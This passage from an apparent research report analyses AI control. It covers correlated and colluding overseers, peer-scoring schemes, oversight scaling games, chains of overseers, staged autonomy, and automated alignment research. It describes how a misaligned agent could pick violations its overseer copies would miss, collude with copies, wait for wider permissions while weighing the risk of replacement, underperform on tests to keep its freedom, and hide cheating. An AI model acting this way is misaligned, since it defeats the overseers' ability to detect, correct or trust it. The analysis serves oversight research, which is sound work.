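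### Several overseers with the same blind spot

How much a second overseer protects against collusion and mistakes depends on whether the two overseers fail on the same violations. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of violations. The table shows how often both miss a violation, and the largest gain the designer can deter with a penalty of 6 if both check every task.

| How the overseers' errors are related | Both miss | Largest gain deterred |
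|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 594 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 103 |
| Always fail together | 10% | 54 |

With one overseer, the largest gain the designer can deter is also 54, so a second overseer that misses whenever the first does adds no deterrence. In the middle row, the chance that both overseers miss is 0.055. This is the chance of two independent misses, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, plus the correlation times the variance of a single miss, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045.

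Adding copies of an overseer does not help with violations that every copy misses. Suppose 5 per cent of violations are invisible to every copy of a model, and the copies miss others independently, so that each misses 10 per cent in total. Two copies together miss 5.3 per cent, and ten still miss 5 per cent. Pairing one copy with a weaker overseer that misses 20 per cent of violations, independently of the first, would reduce the combined figure to 2 per cent. The designer should therefore sometimes prefer a less able overseer that works differently. This will usually mean more false alarms, because overseers that miss different violations also tend to raise different false alarms.

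Copies of one model are the most likely to share errors. Giving them different instructions or evidence may make their errors somewhat less alike, but they still have the same training. Models from different companies are probably less alike, although they learn from much of the same public text and companies use similar training methods. A difference in developer is therefore poor evidence that two models are independent.

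A designer can use planted violations to measure how often two overseers miss the same ones. Suppose both overseers check the same 1,000 planted violations and each misses 100. The number missed by both should be about 10 if their errors are independent, about 55 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 100 if the overseers always fail together. The measurement covers only the kinds of violation that the designer thought to plant.

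These percentages also assume that violations are unrelated to what the overseers can see. A capable agent can choose violations they are likely to miss. If the agent is a copy of its overseers, it can estimate what they would miss by testing whether it would detect the same flaw in someone else's work. It could then get past all ten copies every time without communicating with any of them.

### Scoring agents on what they say about one another

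The scoring scheme mentioned earlier treats each agent's report as a forecast of the others' reports and rewards accuracy. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this with two agents whose task can be read as deciding whether to fund a project. The project is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If it is sound, both agents see a good sign. If it is flawed, one agent, chosen at random, sees a bad sign and the other sees a good one. The designer wants both agents to fund the project only if it is sound, but each agent prefers to fund it regardless.

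An agent that sees a good sign believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent saw one too. An agent that sees a bad sign knows that the other saw a good one. These beliefs lead to the following scores.

| Agent's report | Score if the other reports "good" | Score if the other reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Bad | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw a good sign expects a payoff of 5/9 from honesty and 1/3 from lying. An agent that saw a bad sign expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is 2/9 better in both cases. The mechanism also cancels each agent's preference for funding and allows only the recommended action. With these rules, the designer gets the right decision every time without seeing whether the project is sound.

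Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any rule the agents can carry out, if each type of agent holds different beliefs about the others. This condition is a serious limitation for AI control, because no multiple of the scores can separate an aligned agent from a misaligned one if both expect exactly the same reports from their colleagues. The designer must also know what each type believes.

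Honesty is again only one equilibrium, and Bergemann and colleagues have not yet ruled out the others. In the funding example, suppose one agent always reports "bad" and the other always reports "good". The first scores 1 every time and would get 7/9 by switching, while the second scores 1/9 and would get −1. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is also an equilibrium. The reports contain no information, and the designer never funds anything, which is the wrong decision half the time.

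A binding deal can be worse for the designer because it benefits both agents. If they agree always to report "good", each scores 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 for honesty. They also get to fund every project. Multiplying the scores by 18 does not help, because collusion then earns each agent 14 and honesty 12. Either agent could do better by breaking the agreement, so two separate agents might not keep it. Two copies of a model are more likely to keep it, because if both break it, each scores −1.

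The designer can remove the gain from this deal by deducting 4/9 of a point from an agent's score whenever the other reports "good". This doesn't change either agent's own incentive to be honest, since neither controls the other's report. An honest pair and a pair that always reports "good" then earn the same total, 2/3, so the pair has no reason to prefer honesty. Even a slight preference for funding that the mechanism failed to cancel would lead it to lie. Scoring can keep a single agent honest because another agent's report may contradict it, but two agents that coordinate their reports remove that check.

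Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, find a similar limit when agents with related information decide on a public good. The designer can get the efficient outcome if the agents don't collude, but if they do, the best mechanism they have no reason to undermine falls short of efficiency.

Peer scoring has some experimental support. Bergemann and colleagues describe 2026 work by Qiu, Carroll and Allen in which an expert model estimated how one model's answers predict another's, so the designer did not need to know the models' beliefs. Training on answers ranked by these scores recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost when researchers trained it to deceive. The method worked better when the participating models were larger relative to the expert, which is encouraging for a weak overseer. Models that coordinated their answers would be a harder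 test.

### Making agents' rewards depend on one another

Competition can correct biases that the designer cannot observe. Bergemann and colleagues consider two agents that both know the right action, θ, and each choose an action. The designer does not know either bias but knows how they are related. In the simplest case, the biases are equal and opposite. If they are 0.3 and −0.3, then without intervention one agent overshoots θ by 0.3, the other undershoots it by 0.3, and the designer's combined loss is 0.18.

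When the agents' biases are equal and opposite, the reward formula becomes a penalty for disagreement. If the designer penalizes each agent by 4.5 times the square of the gap between their actions, the agents move towards each other until one overshoots by 0.03 and the other undershoots by 0.03. The combined loss falls to 0.0018, a hundredth of its original value, and larger penalties reduce it further. When the biases are related in a more complicated way, the designer infers both from the remaining gap and adjusts each agent's reward accordingly.

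Side deals between the two agents do little damage to this arrangement because their interests are opposed. If they agreed to maximise their combined payoff, they would take account of both charges and move even closer to the right action, to within about 0.016.

The scheme fails if the agents want the same thing. Two agents that both have a bias of 0.3 choose the same action, 0.3 too high. Because there is no gap between them, neither is charged, and the designer's loss stays at 0.18. Two copies of one model would probably produce this result without any agreement between them. An error about how the biases are related is less damaging. If they are 0.3 and −0.1, the same charge reduces the loss from 0.10 to about 0.02, because the agents still choose actions near the midpoint of what they want, which is 0.1 too high.

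A designer who wants agents to restrain one another therefore has to find or train agents with opposing biases, and know how those biases are related. Bergemann and colleagues regard the case where the agents could have any combination of biases as an open problem.

### How models have treated one another

Evidence on whether models protect one another is mixed, and rewards appear to explain much of the variation. In debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic and the solver were the same model, but this did not make the critic lenient when attacking was rewarded more.

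The agents in the Hugging Face incident did cooperate against their designer's wishes, but most had a common interest in passing the test. The theory explains both cases better than a general loyalty among models would. But no overseer in either case had to choose between the designer's reward and a hidden goal it shared with the agent, which is the situation where collusion would be hardest to prevent.

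## How long the designer's advantages last

AI models keep improving, so an advantage that holds against this year's agent may fail against next year's. How long it lasts depends on the *level* of capability, which is how much the agent can do, and the *capability gap*, which is how far the agent's ability exceeds the overseer's. If developers make both the agent and the overseer ten times as able, the level rises but the gap, measured as a ratio, stays the same.

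| Advantage | What weakens it |
|---|---|
| Barriers around the agent | A higher level, because a stronger agent finds flaws that a weaker one would miss |
| Penalties | A higher level, because the agent can gain more from a violation |
| Review by a weaker model | A wider gap |
| Tests disguised as real work | A wider gap between the agent and whoever builds the tests |
| Debate | A wider gap between the judge and the debaters, or between the debaters |
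| Interactive proofs | Neither, for problems with an exact mathematical description |
| Erasing the agent's memory | Neither, as long as the barriers hold |

An overseer that keeps pace with the agent may still fail to deter violations, because the agent's gain from them can grow. By the deterrence formula, with a penalty of 6, an overseer that misses 10 per cent of violations can deter a gain of at most 54. If the overseer and the agent improve together, the overseer may still miss 10 per cent while the agent's gain from a violation doubles to 108. To deter that gain, the overseer would have to miss no more than about 5 per cent.

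### Oversight as a game between unequal players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures most directly how oversight depends on the gap. In its games, one language model acts as an overseer and tries to stop another, the agent, from misbehaving. The paper rates the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in 11. Each model has two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as agent, and a separate rating for general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

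Skill at a game does not always rise with general ability. A toddler cannot play chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are. Engels and colleagues therefore expect skill to stay flat at first, then rise linearly with general ability, and finally level off. They found this pattern in a counting game in which players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their skill stopped rising once they found the winning strategy.

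An overseer can become less likely to win even if it remains equal to the agent in general ability, because the agent's skill at the oversight game may rise faster with that ability. Suppose the two are evenly matched in a game, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to the overseer's skill and two to the agent's. If both gain 100 points of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50 to 36 per cent. A designer should therefore look for forms of oversight in which the overseer benefits more from general ability than the agent does.

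Engels and colleagues studied four games and used the fitted lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an agent 400 points above it.

| Game | What the overseer does | Who benefits more from general ability | Overseer's success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two models is arguing for the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Tries, with others, to identify a hidden opponent in the group | Overseer | 13.5% |
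| Backdoor Code | Reviews a program for a hidden fault | Agent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to keep a fictional AI contained in a story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The best of these results, a 51.7 per cent success rate in debate, means almost no oversight, because a judge who guessed between the two sides would be right half the time. In the other games, the overseer fails at least 86 per cent of the time.

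However, the models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points, so the estimates for a gap of 400 assume that the straight lines continue beyond the data. This is doubtful for Backdoor Code. Within the tested range, even the strongest agents succeeded only about half the time against the weakest overseers. More capable agents did better because more of their faults worked, not because they hid them better, and this source of improvement runs out once all the faults work.

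The games also differ from real oversight. Developers do use models to review code and judge arguments, but here the researchers assigned the debaters their sides, and a person would often have spotted the hidden faults. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the agent had to convince that model rather than defeat an actual safeguard. In every game, the agent worked against the overseer because the researchers had prompted it to.

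Nobody appears to have repeated the study with newer models, but there are related experiments. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-mini oversaw the larger GPT-5.4 on software tasks, and the researchers set a target rate of misalignment beforehand. With a target of 5 per cent, the actual rate was 7.1 per cent with one overseer and 6.4 per cent with two. With a target of 20 per cent, the rates were 21.4 and 20.7 per cent. A weak overseer can apparently keep a stronger model close to a chosen rate, but the overshoot was proportionally largest at the strictest target. According to Overman and Bayati, 2024 research on weak models judging strong ones found that oversight works in some conditions but fails when the capability gap is too large.

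### Chains of overseers

When the untrusted model is much more capable than the trusted one, a designer can try to close the gap in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. The capability gap is smaller at each step, but every step has to succeed, because a misaligned model that goes undetected at one step becomes the overseer in the next.

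Whether extra steps help depends on how well an overseer does against an agent of equal ability. The table below applies the formula of Engels and colleagues to a gap of 800 points, assuming that each side's skill rises by one point for every point of general ability.

| Number of steps | Success if an overseer beats an equal 99% of the time | Success if an overseer beats an equal 50% of the time |
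|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 82% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.3% |

Intermediate steps turn an even chance of success into a good one if the game strongly favours the overseer, but otherwise they only add opportunities to fail. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and a single step is best for larger gaps. The success rates at a gap of 400 are already based on the best number of steps, so a longer chain would not improve them.

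The formula multiplies the steps' chances of success, which assumes that the steps are independent. Shared blind spots make a second overseer of the same agent less useful, but they make a chain of steps more likely to succeed as a whole. If two steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time and always fail together, both succeed 90 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent if they are independent. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, so nobody knows how real steps would depend on one another.

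A developer that keeps building more capable models has to go through this repeatedly. If each round fails with probability p and any failure is permanent, the chance that the developer is still in control after k rounds is (1 − p)ᵏ. Engels and colleagues express this as a half-life, the time until the chance falls to one half. At three rounds a year, the half-life is 2.2 years if p is 10 per cent and 23 years if p is 1 per cent. Treating every failure as permanent is pessimistic, since developers have so far stopped the escaped agents they know about, but assuming a constant p is optimistic if the capability gap widens.

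### From a gap to a delay

Trusted models are usually older because developers need time to test a model, watch it in use and find its faults. The capability gap then equals the rate of progress multiplied by the delay before developers trust a model. METR measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time the task takes a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original measure. At that rate, a six-month delay means the newest model can complete tasks 2^(6/4), or 2.8, times as long as those the trusted model can.

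| Doubling time | Three-month delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

With steady progress and a fixed delay, an overseer in principle never falls further behind. If progress speeds up, the gap widens. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, developers would have to cut the delay from six months to three to keep the gap at a factor of 2.8. That may be hard, because a model that can do longer tasks probably needs longer tests.

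These factors do not convert directly into Elo points, and equal factors are not always equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 of the tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

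People also disagree about how fast AI is improving now. METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

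Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models do far worse on real work than METR's measure suggests. By his adjusted figures, they succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Extrapolations from METR's measure give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times its tasks with generally skilled programmers, and an expert may need only a tenth as long. Naam considers the remaining difference large, and he finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He also cites economists who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

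METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. It added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This unevenness may matter more for control than the average rate. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the result. Software can easily check whether an attack on a computer system worked, but evaluating another model's plan often takes judgment that models are slower to acquire. Models could therefore improve faster as attackers than as overseers, in which case the designer's advantage would shrink even if the designer could trust every new model immediately.

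An overseer can also lose an advantage because of how developers build a model. By spring 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which made that reasoning more useful to a monitor. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Fortune (2026) describes safety experts who worried less about Astra than about rivals extending its design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

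### Autonomy granted in stages

A developer can give a new model little freedom at first and more later. Tian analyses a scheme like this, in which the designer decides in each period how much control (such as computing time or access to tools) to give the agent. Only the agent knows how much it values control, and it chooses how intensively to use what it gets.

The designer holds back some control because an agent that values control highly could otherwise claim to value it less and get better terms. The agent's initial information gradually goes out of date, so this restriction shrinks in proportion to ρᵗ⁻¹, where t is the period and ρ measures how persistent the agent's private information is. The designer also holds back control because it cannot see how the agent uses that control and has limited rewards to influence the agent's choices. The table shows an example where the ideal amount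 of control is 1.2 and ρ is one half.

| Period | Withheld because of what the agent knows | Withheld because of what the agent might do | Control granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 1.03 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

The agent gets more control here because its early knowledge goes out of date, not because it has proved anything by behaving well. A hidden goal might never go out of date. In that case (ρ = 1), the designer would withhold the same amounts in every period, and the control granted would stay at 0.85. Tian also assumes that the designer can commit to the whole scheme beforehand, and leaves limited commitment to later work.

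A clean record can help rule out an agent that breaks rules impulsively, but not one that waits. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. A misaligned agent is equally likely to be impulsive, violating the rules at random in 1 per cent of tasks, or patient, complying until it has much wider permissions. If inspections catch every violation, 1,000 clean tasks practically rule out an impulsive agent. But a patient agent would have the same record, so the chance of misalignment falls only to 5.3 per cent, and a million more clean tasks would not reduce it further.

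Waiting is risky for the agent, because the developer may replace it before its opportunity comes. Suppose a violation now is worth 4 to the agent, and one in a year, with wider permissions, would be worth 100. If the developer has a 5 per cent chance of replacing the agent each month, the agent has a 54 per cent chance of lasting the year. Waiting is then worth 54 on average, so the agent waits. If the later violation were worth only 6, waiting would be worth 3.2, and the agent would do better to act immediately, when its narrower permissions limit the harm it can do.

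Developers can make waiting unprofitable for an agent by widening permissions slowly relative to how often they replace models. This does not work if the agent expects its successor to share its goal, because it then loses little when the developer replaces it.

### Whether control buys time

Even if the designer's advantages don't last, control may be worthwhile because it gives developers time. The argument is that they can use capable but untrusted models for safety research, and that this research will make later models trustworthy before control fails.

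This requires a period in which models are capable enough to help but not capable enough to defeat the controls. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models already speed up AI development considerably, although researchers there use them mainly as assistants rather than as replacements. The length of the period is hard to estimate. Suppose models become useful for safety research when they can do 8-hour tasks, and can defeat the controls when they can do 512-hour tasks. The difference is six doublings of task length, which take two years if each doubling takes four months and one year if each takes two. Models also shorten the period by speeding up AI development.

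The thresholds for usefulness and danger may be much closer together. OpenAI says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. If Naam is right about slow progress on real work, the designer's advantages could last longer, but models would do less useful research during that time.

The research also has to make later models trustworthy. The best evidence that it might is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, groups of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to reduce one failure, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small model. The agents proposed training methods, tried them out and built on one another's results. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved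 the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for the researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

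The study supports a narrower claim than the argument needs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner originally called it *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title adds an important qualification, "well-characterized". The agents worked on failures that existing tests can measure. A model that behaves well whenever it might be under test would do well on those tests both before and after the training. Chen and colleagues cite a warning that automated research can be dangerous where people have to judge the results, because they may miss errors.

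Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. In some of them, agents concealed a step that broke the rules. The rate is low for agents under strong pressure to improve a score. But an agent that wanted to sabotage the research would probably hide its cheating better, and one undetected case could do great harm if developers used the resulting method to train the next overseer.

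Overseers also have to improve fast enough. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed people at working out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This suggests that developers can automate some oversight research, but that research may still get harder faster than capabilities research does.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which developers divide AI labour between capabilities and oversight. In one example, they move just enough labour to oversight to keep capability growth exponential rather than explosive. By the time capability has grown 100-fold, 90 per cent of the labour goes to oversight. But if both started at 1, oversight has grown only about 13-fold, because each improvement makes the next one much harder. If oversight research became harder only as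 quickly as capabilities research does, oversight would have grown about 82-fold. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the paper recommends measuring how quickly oversight research gets harder as well as how much developers spend on it.

Developers may also skip checks to save time or money, even when they have enough capable overseers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by supplying better monitoring tools, or widen it by creating more work to oversee.

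Finally, developers have to notice when the period is ending. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when the comparison includes unreleased models. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR took the findings to mean that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Noticing late has the same effect as a delay in trusting models. With a doubling time of four months, models are already at 1.7 times the threshold if developers notice three months late.

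Acting on a measurement can also make it less accurate. In another of Tian's examples, an agent loses freedom if its test score is high, so it holds back. Suppose an agent could score 1.0 but scores 0.7 if the designer always uses the score to decide on deployment. It would score 0.85 if the designer used it half the time and 1.0 if the designer never did. A designer who knew how much the agent valued deployment could calculate the missing 0.3 and add it back, but designers usually don't know this.

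Developers can allow for this uncertainty by acting before they have proof. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for work involving Astra because the model *might* have a critical level of hacking ability. A significant number of projects stayed paused until they met the new standard. Restricting a model this early shortens the useful period, but OpenAI limited the disruption by moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first.
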